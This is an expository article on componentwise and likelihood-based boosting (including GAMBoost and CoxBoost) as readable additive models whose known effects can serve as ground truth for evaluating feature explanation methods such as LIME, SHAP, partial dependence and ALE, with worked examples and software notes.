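# Componentwise boosting as a ground truth for testing feature explanation methods on tabular data

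## Additive models, black boxes and explanations after the fact

Feature explanation methods estimate how much each input of a prediction model contributes to the model's output. People mostly apply them to models that are too complicated to read, where the estimates are hard to check because the right answer is unknown. One way to test the methods is to run them on a model that people can read and compare the estimates with the model itself. Componentwise boosting, a fitting procedure from statistics, produces such models. It builds the prediction as a sum of curves, one per feature, in many small steps that each adjust a single curve. Features that are never selected in any step are left out of the model.

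### Models that are sums of curves

Each row of the data table describes one case, for instance a house. The columns hold its features x_1, ..., x_p, such as floor area and age, and one more column holds the outcome y, here the price. A prediction model is a function f(x) that predicts y from a row's feature values.

Some such functions fit on a page. Others, like a deep neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees, involve so much arithmetic that reading it tells a person next to nothing. A model of that sort is a black box: one can feed it rows and collect predictions, and that is about all. A glass-box model is the opposite, a model whose full computation a person can read and understand. Additive models belong to the glass-box kind. They have the form

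g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + ... + f_p(x_p)

where E[y] is the expected outcome for a row, b is a constant, and each f_j is a shape function, a curve that gives the contribution of feature j at every value the feature can take. Suppose b is 300,000, the curve for floor area stands at +40,000 for a house of 120 square metres, and the curve for age stands at −15,000 for a house of fifty years. If those are the only two features, and g changes nothing, the model predicts a price of 325,000, and there is no mystery about where the number came from.

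The right-hand side is the additive predictor. The function g on the left is the link function, which puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. Prices often need no conversion, but probabilities do, because they must stay between 0 and 1 while a sum of curves can take any value. The usual choice for probabilities is the log-odds, g(p) = log(p/(1−p)). On that scale, raising the additive predictor from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 2 to 3 raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.95. The effect of a contribution on the probability therefore depends on the contributions of the other features. A model can be additive in log-odds but not in probabilities, so it matters which of the two an explanation method is given.

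*The Evolution of Boosting Algorithms* (Mayr, Binder and colleagues, 2014) describes additive models of this type as "by definition no black boxes", since anyone can plot the direction, size and shape of each feature's effect. It contrasts them with most machine-learning algorithms, which may predict very well but leave the role of each feature unclear.

A term that depends on one feature alone is a main effect. An interaction is a part of the prediction that depends on several features jointly and that no one can split into one-feature terms. House prices supply an ordinary example, which comes from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning software library. In a model of median house prices, the age of the houses hardly matters where households average more than two people. Where they average fewer than two, the predicted price depends strongly on age. No single curve for age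 can be right in both places, and an additive model has only one curve for age to offer. (Here too the scale counts. If a model multiplies a factor for floor area by a factor for age, the two features interact in the price, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the interaction is gone.)

### What an explainer returns

An explainer is a post-hoc explanation method, which means it is applied to a model that has already been fitted. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ask that an explainer work on any model, so it may only query the model for predictions. A readable model doesn't need an explainer. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but that a complex model must be explained with a simpler approximation of it.

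The word "explanation" covers several kinds of output, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. A feature attribution explains one prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. An effect curve shows how the prediction changes over one feature's whole range, such as the predicted price of a house as its age runs from zero to a hundred years. An importance ranking orders the features by how much they matter to the model overall, and it carries the least information of the three. *pdp*, an R Journal article on software for drawing effect curves, calls ranking variables "only part of the story". A ranking with age at the top, for example, doesn't show whether old houses are expensive or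 cheap.

It is easier to turn curves into attributions, and attributions into rankings, than to go the other way. The curve for age, read at fifty years, gives the attribution for a fifty-year-old house, and the average size of each feature's attributions over all rows gives a ranking. To score attribution methods and curve methods on one scale, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, had to turn attributions into curves. They sorted the attributions by feature value into twenty bins and averaged within each bin, a step that is not part of either attribution method they studied. As they also point out, two methods can agree exactly on the importance of the features and still produce different curves, so a test that compares only rankings would miss the difference.

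Of the four best-known explainers treated in what follows, two return curves and two return attributions.

- Partial dependence, which goes back to Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, sets one feature to a chosen value in every row of the table, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values.
- Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed because partial dependence asks the model about combinations of values far from any real data, average the effect of a small step in the feature over rows that already lie near the chosen value, and add these averages up along the range.
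- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, perturbs one row many times, collects the model's predictions for the perturbed copies, and fits a simple linear model in which the copies closest to the original count most.
- SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, splits the gap between the average prediction and the prediction at hand among the features, giving each feature the average change that occurs when its value becomes known, over all orders in which the values could become known.

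### Checking an answer that nobody knows

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At least some of those explanations must mislead a reader who takes them at face value, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones.

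Examining the explanation more closely does not help much either. Suppose an explainer reports that a model of house prices relies heavily on the listing number. The explainer may be wrong, or the model may really use the listing number, in which case the explanation is right and the model is bad. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, that people cannot confidently tell these cases apart. To have a correct answer to compare with, they would need to know the model's internal reasoning, which is what they wanted the explainer for.

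The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers 312 papers, published from 2014 to 2020, that introduced an explanation method. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked sensible. Other researchers use indirect scores. Dembinsky and colleagues collected metrics from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. One common score measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions, but two computations can reach the same output in different ways. Another common approach deletes the features that the explanation identifies as important and measures how much the prediction changes, but this tends to produce inputs unlike the training data. Selbæk and Hammer tested several scores by deliberately damaging explanations. Two established measures, which reward an explanation for being simple or concentrated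 on few features, scored the damaged explanations higher than the intact ones.

The alternative is to test explanation methods where the correct explanation is known. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) group such tests by whether that explanation comes from human annotation, simulated data or an interpretable model.

In evaluation by human annotation, people mark the features that ought to matter, and the explainer scores well if it picks the same ones. This measures whether an explanation is plausible, and it can give a low score to a correct one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by relying on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the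 training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. An explainer that reported "Posting" would be correct but would lose points, because an annotator would never mark the word as relevant. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on explanation maps for image classifiers, makes the more general objection that models pick up shortcuts that differ from human intuition, so annotated real data cannot serve as ground truth.

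In a test on simulated data, a researcher writes down the rule that generates the outcome, trains a black box on the resulting data, and checks whether the explainer recovers the rule. The weakness of this test is that the black box may not have learned that rule. For example, simulated house prices might depend on floor area alone, in a table that also lists the number of rooms. Large houses have more rooms, so a model could predict quite well while relying on the room count. An explainer that reported the room count would then be marked wrong even though it described the model correctly. High accuracy is evidence that the model has learned the intended rule, but as Carmichael and Scheirer note, it doesn't guarantee it. The difficulty is that "the correct explanation" can mean two things. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato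 and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the outcome in the process behind the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. It evaluates an explainer against the latter, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

One way to test an explainer is to fit a glass-box model, hide its workings from the explainer, and compare the explainer's output with what the model computes. This requires no annotator and no assumption about what a black box has learned. How much the check can reveal depends on what the researcher reads off the model. Carmichael and Scheirer distinguish studies that check only which features the model uses, studies that compare rankings, studies that rely on a stand-in such as gradients, and studies that compare the exact amount each feature adds to the prediction. Exact amounts are the most demanding standard, and they also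 determine which features the model uses and how they rank.

The readable-model check has been surprisingly rare, given its advantages. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* lists seven papers that used it, compared with eighteen that used simulated data and about sixty that compared explanations with what people expect from domain knowledge. One likely reason is that the check tests explainers on models that people can already understand without them.

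### The argument for boosted additive models

The case for using componentwise boosting as the readable model comes down to three premises:

1. Whoever holds a boosted additive model knows its effects exactly.
2. A correct explainer must return those effects.
3. An explainer's score on additive models tells us how it behaves on the models that people need explained.

The first premise looks the safest, because the shape functions are the model and fully describe how it predicts. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an additive model may stop being interpretable once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, but this is much less of a problem for a test, in which a computer compares numbers, than for a human reader. Boosting also helps by leaving some features out. A feature that never entered the model has a true effect of exactly zero, so the test can also check whether the explainer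 wrongly assigns it an effect. The shape functions describe how the fitted model uses floor area, but the housing market may work differently.

Carmichael and Scheirer explicitly endorse the second premise for their own test, writing that perfect explanations "should be exactly equal" to the contributions in the model. They still had to convert units before comparing the two, because LIME returns slopes, SHAP returns deviations from an average, and a shape function returns neither. They criticise earlier studies for comparing explainer outputs directly with regression coefficients, which marks some correct answers as errors. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed. If that holds even for a plain sum of curves, an explainer could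 fail to match the shape functions without being wrong, because it was computing something else. The different definitions should diverge least for an additive model, but whether they coincide there has to be worked out for each method.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which combines two claims. The first, made by Carmichael and Scheirer, is that an explainer that does badly on readable additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on black boxes, which typically contain more interactions and more complicated ones. This seems reasonable, though it falls short of a proof. The second claim, that an explainer that does well on additive models will also do well on black boxes, is much weaker. A model without interactions has no joint effects to divide between two features, so an explainer can get every curve right without its handling of joint effects being tested.

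## How componentwise gradient boosting builds a sparse additive model

A componentwise boosted model has no interactions because each step of the fit adds a function of one feature, and a sum of such functions cannot contain an interaction. The method descends from Friedman's 2001 paper, which presented boosting as a general way to reduce a loss function in small steps and also introduced partial dependence. According to Mayr and colleagues, Bühlmann and Yu gave each feature its own base learner in 2003, a simple model such as a smooth curve, and let only the best one contribute to each step. *Boosting Algorithms* (Bühlmann and Hothorn, 2007) sets out the general version described next.

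### The algorithm

Whoever fits the model chooses a loss function ρ(y, f), which measures how bad it is to predict f when the outcome is y. They also choose a base learner for each feature, a step length ν (nu) and a stopping iteration m_stop. The fit then runs like this:

1. Start from an offset f^[0], a constant prediction for every row. The usual choice is the constant with the lowest average loss, which for squared error is the mean outcome.
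2. For each row i, compute the negative gradient of the loss, u_i = −∂ρ(y_i, f)/∂f, at the current prediction. It gives the direction in which the prediction for that row should move, and how strongly the loss would respond.
3. Fit every base learner separately to the values u_1, ..., u_n by least squares. This gives p candidate functions h_1(x_1), ..., h_p(x_p).
4. Keep the candidate that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(u_i − h_j(x_ij))², and discard the rest.
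5. Add a fraction ν of it to the model.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the model has received m_stop updates.

With the squared error loss ½(y − f)², the negative gradient is the ordinary residual y − f, so the algorithm repeatedly fits small models to the residuals of the current model.

For yes/no outcomes, the additive predictor f is on the log-odds scale and the negative gradient is y − p, where p is the current predicted probability. A row with outcome 1 and a predicted probability of 0.7 gets the value 0.3. The remaining steps are unchanged. Bühlmann and Hothorn, however, define f as half the log-odds, so their shape functions need to be doubled before being compared with an explainer's log-odds attributions.

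The customary step length is 0.1. A smaller value needs more steps, and Bühlmann and Hothorn regard the exact choice as unimportant so long as it is small. Friedman's algorithm also searched for the best step length at every update, but Schulte and Rügamer (2025), in *Additive Model Boosting*, note that people usually skip the search because it takes computing time and hardly changes the result. They did find one case where the step length matters a lot, a Poisson model boosted on simulated counts. They tried six step lengths from 0.02 to 0.07, and for three of them the updates oscillated and the fit never converged, although all six converged with yes/no outcomes. So 0.1 is a reasonable default for prices or probabilities, but it needs checking with counts.

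### Four rows by hand

Suppose a table has four rows and two features, x_1 = (−1, −1, 1, 1) and x_2 = (−1, 1, −1, 1). The outcome is y = 3x_1 + x_2 = (−4, −2, 2, 4), with no noise. The loss is squared error, the base learners are lines through the origin, and ν is 0.1. The mean outcome is 0, so the offset is 0 and the first residuals equal y.

The least-squares slope of such a line is Σxu/Σx², which is (4 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 3 for x_1 and (4 − 2 − 2 + 4)/4 = 1 for x_2. The line in x_1 leaves a squared error of 4 and the line in x_2 leaves 36, so the algorithm selects the line in x_1 and adds a tenth of it to the model. This gives x_1 a coefficient of 0.3 and leaves residuals of (−3.7, −1.7, 1.7, 3.7).

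In the second step the slope for x_1 has dropped to 2.7, while the slope for x_2 is still 1. (The two features are uncorrelated, so an update to one leaves the other's slope alone. With correlated features, each update to x_1 would also change the slope for x_2.) x_1 wins again, and goes on winning for a while:

| Step | Slope for x_1 | Slope for x_2 | Feature picked | Coefficients afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
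| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | x_1 | 0.30 and 0 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 1.00 | x_1 | 0.57 and 0 |
| 11 | 1.05 | 1.00 | x_1 | 2.06 and 0 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 1.00 | x_2 | 2.06 and 0.10 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 0.90 | x_1 | 2.15 and 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 0.90 | x_2 | 2.15 and 0.19 |
| 31 | 0.36 | 0.35 | x_1 | 2.67 and 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | x_2 | 2.99 and 0.99 |

Each update removes a tenth of the remaining slope, so after k updates the slope left for x_1 is 3 × 0.9^k. This first falls below 1, the slope of x_2, after eleven updates, so x_2 enters at step 12. The two features then alternate, and their coefficients gradually approach 3 and 1.

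Stopping after step 11 gives the model f(x) = 2.06x_1. Its coefficient is nearly a third smaller than the one in the rule that generated the data, and x_2 is missing. When testing explainers on this model, the correct effect of x_2 is exactly zero, even though x_2 helped to produce the outcome.

Schulte and Rügamer derive the same shrinkage for a variant of the algorithm that updates all the coefficients together at each step. After k steps, each coefficient equals 1 − (1 − ν)^k times its least-squares value. For the four-row table, this would give coefficients of 2.06 and 0.69 after eleven steps. The componentwise version follows the same formula for each feature in that table, but k counts only the steps that picked that feature. The joint variant shrinks the coefficients as much as the componentwise version does, but it includes every feature.

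### Why the steps add up to one curve per feature

After m steps the model is

f^[m](x) = f^[0] + ν · (h^[1] + h^[2] + ... + h^[m])

where each h^[k] depends only on the feature that step k picked. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so one can sort these terms by feature. All the terms in x_1 together make up the shape function f_1, all the terms in x_2 make up f_2, and so on. In the four-row example, eleven lines in x_1 add up to a single line with slope 2.06. A feature that no step picked has no terms, and its shape function is zero everywhere.

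In practice, people get a feature's effect from such a model by summing everything its base learner contributed over the whole fit. Obster, Heumann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Using interpretable boosting algorithms for modeling environmental and agricultural data*, where they modelled whether 801 fruit farmers in Chile and Tunisia were financially vulnerable to climate hazards. They point out that one can also look up which feature entered at which step.

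The algorithm never removes a feature, but each step adds at most one new one, so a model stopped after fifty steps contains at most fifty features. It usually contains far fewer, because most steps select a feature already in the model.

### Base learners, and why they are weak

The choice of base learner determines what the shape functions can look like.

- A line gives a straight-line effect, and the boosted model is an ordinary linear model with shrunken coefficients.
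- A penalised spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, with a penalty on wiggliness. Sums of splines are again smooth curves.
- A two-leaf tree, or stump, splits a feature at one threshold and predicts one constant on each side. Many stumps in the same feature add up to a staircase.

Bühlmann and Hothorn recommend choosing the kind of base learner first and then making it weak, meaning stable but too simple, such as a spline with only about four degrees of freedom. (Degrees of freedom measure flexibility; a straight line through the origin has one.) Later steps can repair a fit that is too simple, because the residuals still contain whatever the earlier steps missed, but they are not designed to undo a fit that has fitted noise.

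Suppose the model has a single feature, and one spline fit with ν = 1 captures a share λ of some pattern in the residuals. After m steps the model has captured 1 − (1 − λ)^m of it. For a broad bend with λ = 0.5, five steps capture 97%. For a fine wiggle with λ = 0.01, they capture 5%. Boosting therefore fits broad shapes before fine detail, much of which is noise. Bühlmann and Hothorn illustrate this with 100 simulated points scattered around the curve 0.8x + sin(6x). Boosting a weak spline and fitting one well-tuned spline reached about the same lowest error, but the boosted fit got worse much more slowly past its best point. An imprecise choice of m_stop therefore raises the error less than an imprecise choice of flexibility for a single spline.

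The base learners should also be equally weak. A flexible curve can fit chance patterns in the residuals that a line can't, so boosting would select curves too often if it had to choose between the two. To prevent this, Obster and colleagues recommend and use stronger penalties for the more complex base learners, so that all of them have the same degrees of freedom.

The smoothness of a boosted curve depends heavily on when the fitting stops, even though each spline is penalised. Schulte and Rügamer proved that boosted penalised splines converge to the *unpenalised* fit if the algorithm runs long enough, because each step penalises only its own addition and not the total built up so far. In their example, a map of Covid-19 prevalence across the United States, boosting with early stopping roughly matched an ordinary penalised fit, but with many more steps the map moved towards the rough, unpenalised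 one.

### When to stop

The stopping iteration controls both how much the effects are shrunk and how many features enter the model. Running the algorithm to convergence would normally bring in every feature, so feature selection comes from stopping early.

The usual way to choose m_stop is resampling. In ten-fold cross-validation, one splits the rows into ten parts, fits the model on nine of them, and records the loss on the tenth after every boosting step. Repeating this for each part and averaging gives a curve of prediction error against the number of steps. The chosen m_stop is the number of steps at the curve's lowest point, and a final fit on all rows runs for that many steps. Mayr and colleagues stress that the loss on the held-out rows should be the same one the algorithm minimises. For example, one shouldn't use the misclassification rate to choose the stopping point of a model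 fitted with a likelihood loss. They also note that this tuning takes most of the computing time in practice.

The alternative is an information criterion, which needs only one fit because it adds a charge for complexity to the error on the training data. For squared error, Bühlmann and Hothorn use the corrected Akaike information criterion (AIC),

AIC_c(m) = log(s²) + (1 + df/n) / (1 − (df + 2)/n)

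where s² is the mean squared residual after m steps and df is the effective number of parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with complexity, and m_stop is the step at which the total is smallest.

The degrees of freedom, df, measure how strongly each fitted value responds to its own row's outcome, summed over all rows, so df can differ from the number of features in the model. In the four-row example, the model after eleven steps has one feature but a df of only 0.69, because the shrunken line responds 69% as strongly as a full least-squares line would. In Bühlmann and Hothorn's paper, a boosted logistic regression on data from 194 breast cancer patients kept 19 of 32 features and had about 9.1 degrees of freedom.

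This count does not account for the search through all the features for the best one at each step, which is itself a way of adapting to the data. Mayr and colleagues warn that the count is known to be too low, and that the criteria exist for only a few loss functions. Resampling has neither problem, so it is the safer default.

Whichever method is used to choose it, a stopping point tuned for prediction tends to let in too many features. The review *Extending Statistical Boosting* (2014) reports this tendency for squared error, especially when there are many features, and *Probing for sparse and fast variable selection with model-based boosting* (2017) reports the same for cross-validation. One response is to stop earlier. The one-standard-error rule, for example, picks the smallest model whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the minimum. In an example in *Deselection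 of Base-Learners for Statistical Boosting* (2022), this rule and a similar one both stopped at less than half the usual number of steps.

These surplus features do little harm in a test of explainers, though they are a nuisance for someone who wants to know which features matter in the world. Each still has a shape function that anyone can read, and the only drawback is that it leaves one fewer feature with a true effect of zero.

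### The body fat example

Bühlmann and Hothorn tried the method on data from 71 healthy German women. The outcome is body fat, measured by an accurate but expensive X-ray technique. The nine features are age and cheap body measurements: several circumferences and joint breadths, and compound measures such as anthro3a, the sum of the logarithms of three skinfold thicknesses. Garcia and colleagues, who collected the data, had derived a regression equation with three of the nine features by discarding features from a larger model. Bühlmann and Hothorn instead boosted lines with ν = 0.1, first for 100 steps.

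After 100 steps the model contained eight of the nine features, so it had excluded only one. The corrected AIC was lowest at 45 steps, and resampling with 100 bootstrap samples (rows drawn at random with replacement, with the model scored on the rows left out) gave an optimum of about 44 steps. At 45 steps the model contained seven features.

| Feature | Garcia and colleagues' equation | Boosting, 100 steps | Boosting, 45 steps |
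|---|---|---|---|
| Age | – | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Waist circumference | – | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Hip circumference | 0.512 | 0.352 | 0.349 |
| Elbow breadth | – | −0.384 | 0 |
| Knee breadth | 1.902 | 1.737 | 1.522 |
| anthro3a | 8.910 | 3.327 | 3.327 |
| anthro3b | – | 3.657 | 3.605 |
| anthro3c | – | 0.595 | 0.504 |
| anthro4 | – | 0 | 0 |

Early stopping removed elbow breadth and almost removed age, but barely changed the strong effects. The coefficient of anthro3a is identical in the two boosted models, so no step from 46 to 100 updated it.

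The boosted model differs more from the published equation. Both are readable, and the boosted model includes all three of the equation's features, but the coefficient of anthro3a is 8.9 in the equation and 3.3 in the boosted model. Shrinkage probably explains some of the gap. The rest is likely due to anthro3b and anthro3c, which the equation omits and which carry much of the same information as anthro3a.

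Replacing the lines with smoothing splines changed little. The corrected AIC then selected 46 steps, and the curves were close to straight, with some bending, particularly for knee breadth. In a third version, Bühlmann and Hothorn split each spline into its basis functions and let boosting select them individually. That fit needed 2,891 steps and used 21 basis functions, but the curves had much the same shapes.

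The paper also has an example with many more features to choose from, the activity levels of 7,129 genes in 49 breast tumour samples. After 100 steps, the model uses 33 of the genes, and the other 7,096 have no effect on its predictions.

### Boosted trees, the lasso and the EBM

Three other methods are easy to confuse with this one.

Ordinary boosted trees use the same loop with a different base learner. XGBoost, a popular program for boosting trees, usually grows them to a depth of six, so a single tree can split on floor area, then on age, then on something else. The amount such a tree adds for age depends on floor area, and the sum of several hundred such trees is a black box. With two-leaf trees, the model is additive again because each tree can use only one feature. Statisticians have long described all boosting as "additive modeling", but Bühlmann and Hothorn point out that the phrase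 refers to adding up base learners and doesn't imply a model that is additive in the features.

**The lasso** fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty λ · Σ|β_j| on the absolute size of the coefficients. Like boosting, it shrinks coefficients and sets some to exactly zero. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. In the four-row example, a lasso that shrinks the coefficient of x_1 from 3 to 2.67 also shrinks that of x_2 from 1 to 0.67. Boosting reached nearly the same point, 2.67 and 0.65, after 31 steps. Bühlmann and Hothorn cite a proof by Efron and colleagues that, as the step length goes to zero, a close relative of boosting with lines traces out approximately the whole set of lasso solutions. With correlated features, the two methods can give different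 solutions, and neither predicts better in every case. For building test models, boosting has the advantage of extending to curves and other losses with no change in the algorithm.

**The explainable boosting machine (EBM)** is the closest method to componentwise boosting, since it also produces a constant plus one curve per feature. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a documentation page for the InterpretML software library, describes how each round fits a small tree in the first feature to the current residuals, adds a very small fraction of that tree to the model, and then does the same for each remaining feature in turn. The fraction is so small that the order of the features hardly matters.

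This procedure never compares the features with each other, so it includes all of them. When it cycles through the features of the four-row table with ν = 0.1, x_2 has a coefficient of 0.10 after the first round, and after eleven rounds the coefficients are 2.06 for x_1 and 0.69 for x_2. Each feature in that table takes only two values, so a two-leaf tree and a line give the same fit. A pure noise feature would also get a curve, because residuals nearly always show some chance relation to it.

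That textbook contrast holds for the original EBM, but the software has since changed. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, a February 2024 release turned on greedy steps by default. Each greedy step goes to the feature that promises the largest improvement. In *Some hyperparameter questions*, a GitHub discussion, one of the developers explains that pure cycling tended to overfit some features and underfit others. The current defaults use ten greedy steps for every cyclic one, and the cyclic steps only refresh the estimates of how useful each feature is. Setting greedy_ratio to 0 turns the greedy steps off.

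Today's EBM is therefore more like componentwise boosting than most descriptions suggest. I would still not count on it for feature selection, if only because it averages 16 separate fits by default, so a feature has zero effect only if none of the 16 ever used it. The library has separate functions for deleting features after the fit. The default EBM also isn't strictly additive, since it includes terms for pairs of features, about nine pairs for every ten features, and anyone who wants an additive model has to switch them off. Componentwise boosting can also include pairs, but only if the user specifies base learners for them.

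### Software in 2026

The main implementation of componentwise gradient boosting is the R package mboost. It had no releases between August 2024 and July 2026, then three within two months, most recently version 2.9-14 in September 2026 (Hothorn, Buehlmann and colleagues, 2026, *Model-Based Boosting*). The function glmboost builds a model from straight lines, gamboost builds one from smooth curves, and cvrisk does the cross-validation. Another function, blackboost, uses larger trees, so a researcher can fit a readable model and a black box to the same table with the same loss.

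The EBM is also under active development. InterpretML (2026) released version 0.7.7 of the Python library in March 2026, and Jenkins, Nori and colleagues (2026) updated *interpret*, the R version, the same month. Likelihood-based boosting, a related method that chooses each update by its likelihood instead of by a least-squares fit to the gradient, has its own R packages.

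## Likelihood-based boosting and where its results differ

Tutz and Binder (2004) proposed likelihood-based boosting for additive models, under the name GAMBoost, in *Generalized additive modelling with implicit variable selection by likelihood based boosting*. A journal version followed in 2006. Like componentwise gradient boosting, GAMBoost updates one feature per step, but it chooses the feature and the step size differently, so the two methods can produce different curves from the same data.

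### One penalised step

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the outcomes that occurred. Suppose a model predicts a 0.7 probability of outcome 1 for each of two rows, and the outcomes are 1 and 0. The likelihood is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Statisticians usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For yes/no outcomes, the deviance is −2 times this log-likelihood, here 3.12, and lower is better. A model that assigned probability 1 to both observed outcomes would have a deviance of 0. With squared error, the deviance is the sum of squared residuals.

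GAMBoost starts from a constant and then repeats four operations:

1. Hold the current additive predictor fixed as an offset, a number for each row that the new step adds to but cannot change.
2. For each feature separately, estimate a small function that raises the likelihood when added to the offset.
3. Compute the deviance that each of these candidates would give, and pick the feature with the lowest.
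4. Add that feature's function to the model in full.

Likelihood-based boosting keeps its steps small with a penalty instead of a step length ν. For a line with coefficient b, the penalty subtracts ½λb² from the log-likelihood, so a large λ penalizes large coefficients heavily. *An update on statistical boosting in biomedicine* (2017) compares the effect to that of multiplying by a small step length.

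To estimate b, GAMBoost takes one step of Fisher scoring, a standard way of climbing a likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood at b = 0 gives the direction of the climb, and the curvature measures how quickly the slope flattens out. Dividing the slope by the curvature leads to the top of the parabola that has this slope and curvature. (Fisher scoring uses the expected curvature. For log-odds models and the usual models of counts, this equals the actual curvature, so the step is the same as in Newton's method.) With the penalty included, the update for feature j is

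b_j = Σ x_ij(y_i − μ_i) / (Σ w_i x_ij² + λ)

where μ_i is the current predicted mean for row i and w_i is the row's contribution to the curvature. This weight is 1 for squared error, p_i(1 − p_i) for a yes/no outcome with predicted probability p_i, and μ_i for a Poisson model of counts.

For splines the formula has the same structure, with matrices in place of sums:

γ_j = (Z_jᵀWZ_j + λΛ)⁻¹ Z_jᵀ(y − μ)

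Z_j contains the values of the spline's basis functions in each row, W contains the weights, and Λ penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients, which keeps the curve smooth. Tutz and Binder take a single scoring step because later boosting steps can correct the remaining error. They found that the exact value of λ was unimportant as long as it was large enough, and chose it so that the fit needed at least 50 steps.

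### How closely the curves followed the true ones

Tutz and Binder tried GAMBoost on simulated data with the additive predictor

c · (−0.7 + x_1 + 2x_3² + sin(5x_5))

which contains a line, a parabola and a wave. All features were uniform between −1 and 1, and any others in the table were pure noise. The constant c set the strength of the signal. Most of the experiments used 100 rows.

In a plotted example with yes/no outcomes, c = 3 and two noise features, the fitted curves looked close to the true ones. The spline curves looked slightly flatter than the truth, as expected from a method that shrinks effects. In a more systematic check with 50 datasets of 200 rows and c = 2, the true curves lay within two standard errors of the average fit.

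Adding noise features increased GAMBoost's prediction error only moderately. Tutz and Binder measured this error on 1,000 new rows by the Kullback–Leibler distance, where lower is better. With c = 3, it rose from 0.84 with five features to 0.91 with twenty and 1.00 with fifty, compared with 1.40 for a model with only a constant. None of the competing programs for smooth additive models could handle fifty features in the yes/no experiments. With the weakest signal and fifty features, however, GAMBoost did worse than the constant-only model. For counts with a strong signal, a conventional additive fit with stepwise selection was slightly better than GAMBoost at five, ten and twenty features.

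In these experiments, five-fold cross-validation often stopped boosting too early, while an approximate AIC stopped it nearer the point of lowest error. This is some evidence against treating resampling as the safer default for choosing the number of steps, but it comes from small samples with few features. The *GAMBoost* package manual recommends cross-validation when there are very many features, where the AIC's degrees of freedom are least reliable.

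### CoxBoost for survival times

Survival data record how long each patient lived or, for patients still alive at the end of the study, how long doctors followed them. The Cox model describes the hazard, the risk of dying at time t among those still alive, as

h(t | x) = h_0(t) · exp(β_1x_1 + ... + β_px_p)

The sum in the exponent is the additive predictor, so effects add up on the log hazard scale. A coefficient of 0.7 means that one more unit of the feature roughly doubles the hazard. The baseline h_0(t) can stay unspecified because the model is fitted with a partial likelihood. For each death, this likelihood uses the probability that this particular patient died, given that one of the patients still at risk died at that time, and h_0(t) cancels out of that probability.

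Binder and Schumacher (2008), in *Allowing for mandatory covariates in boosting estimation of sparse high-dimensional survival models*, applied the penalised scoring step to this likelihood and called the result CoxBoost. With thousands of genes, evaluating the penalised likelihood for every candidate takes too long, so CoxBoost picks the feature with the largest U_j²/(I_j + λ), where U_j is the slope of the partial log-likelihood and I_j its curvature. In their experience, the choices were very close to those made with the full penalised likelihood.

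The penalty can also vary by feature. Setting it to zero for an established clinical score makes the score mandatory, and CoxBoost then updates it before every ordinary step. Binder and Schumacher applied this to data from 222 lymphoma patients with 7,399 gene features. Without the clinical score, CoxBoost, gradient boosting and a lasso-like method produced very similar coefficients and agreed on the six largest. Making the score mandatory improved the predictions and changed the ranking of the genes, and one gene that had seemed minor now had a strong protective effect.

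CoxBoost is still maintained; Zobolas and Binder released version 1.5.1 in December 2025 (*CoxBoost*, 2025). It also covers competing risks, where a patient can reach one of several endpoints, such as death from cancer or from something else. *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025) describes this variant. GAMBoost, by contrast, was last released in May 2013, according to RDocumentation (*GAMBoost*, 2013).

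### When the two algorithms coincide

De Bin (2015), in *Boosting in Cox regression*, rewrote both algorithms in the same notation. For a line in one feature, with u_i as the negative gradient for row i, the updates are:

- Gradient boosting: ν · Σx_ij u_i / Σx_ij²
- Likelihood-based boosting: Σx_ij u_i / (I_j + λ)

The numerators are identical. With squared error, the curvature I_j is simply Σx_ij², and if the features are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, this sum is n for every feature. The two updates are then equal when n/ν = n + λ, or

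λ = n(1 − ν)/ν

With the customary ν of 0.1, λ is nine times the number of rows.

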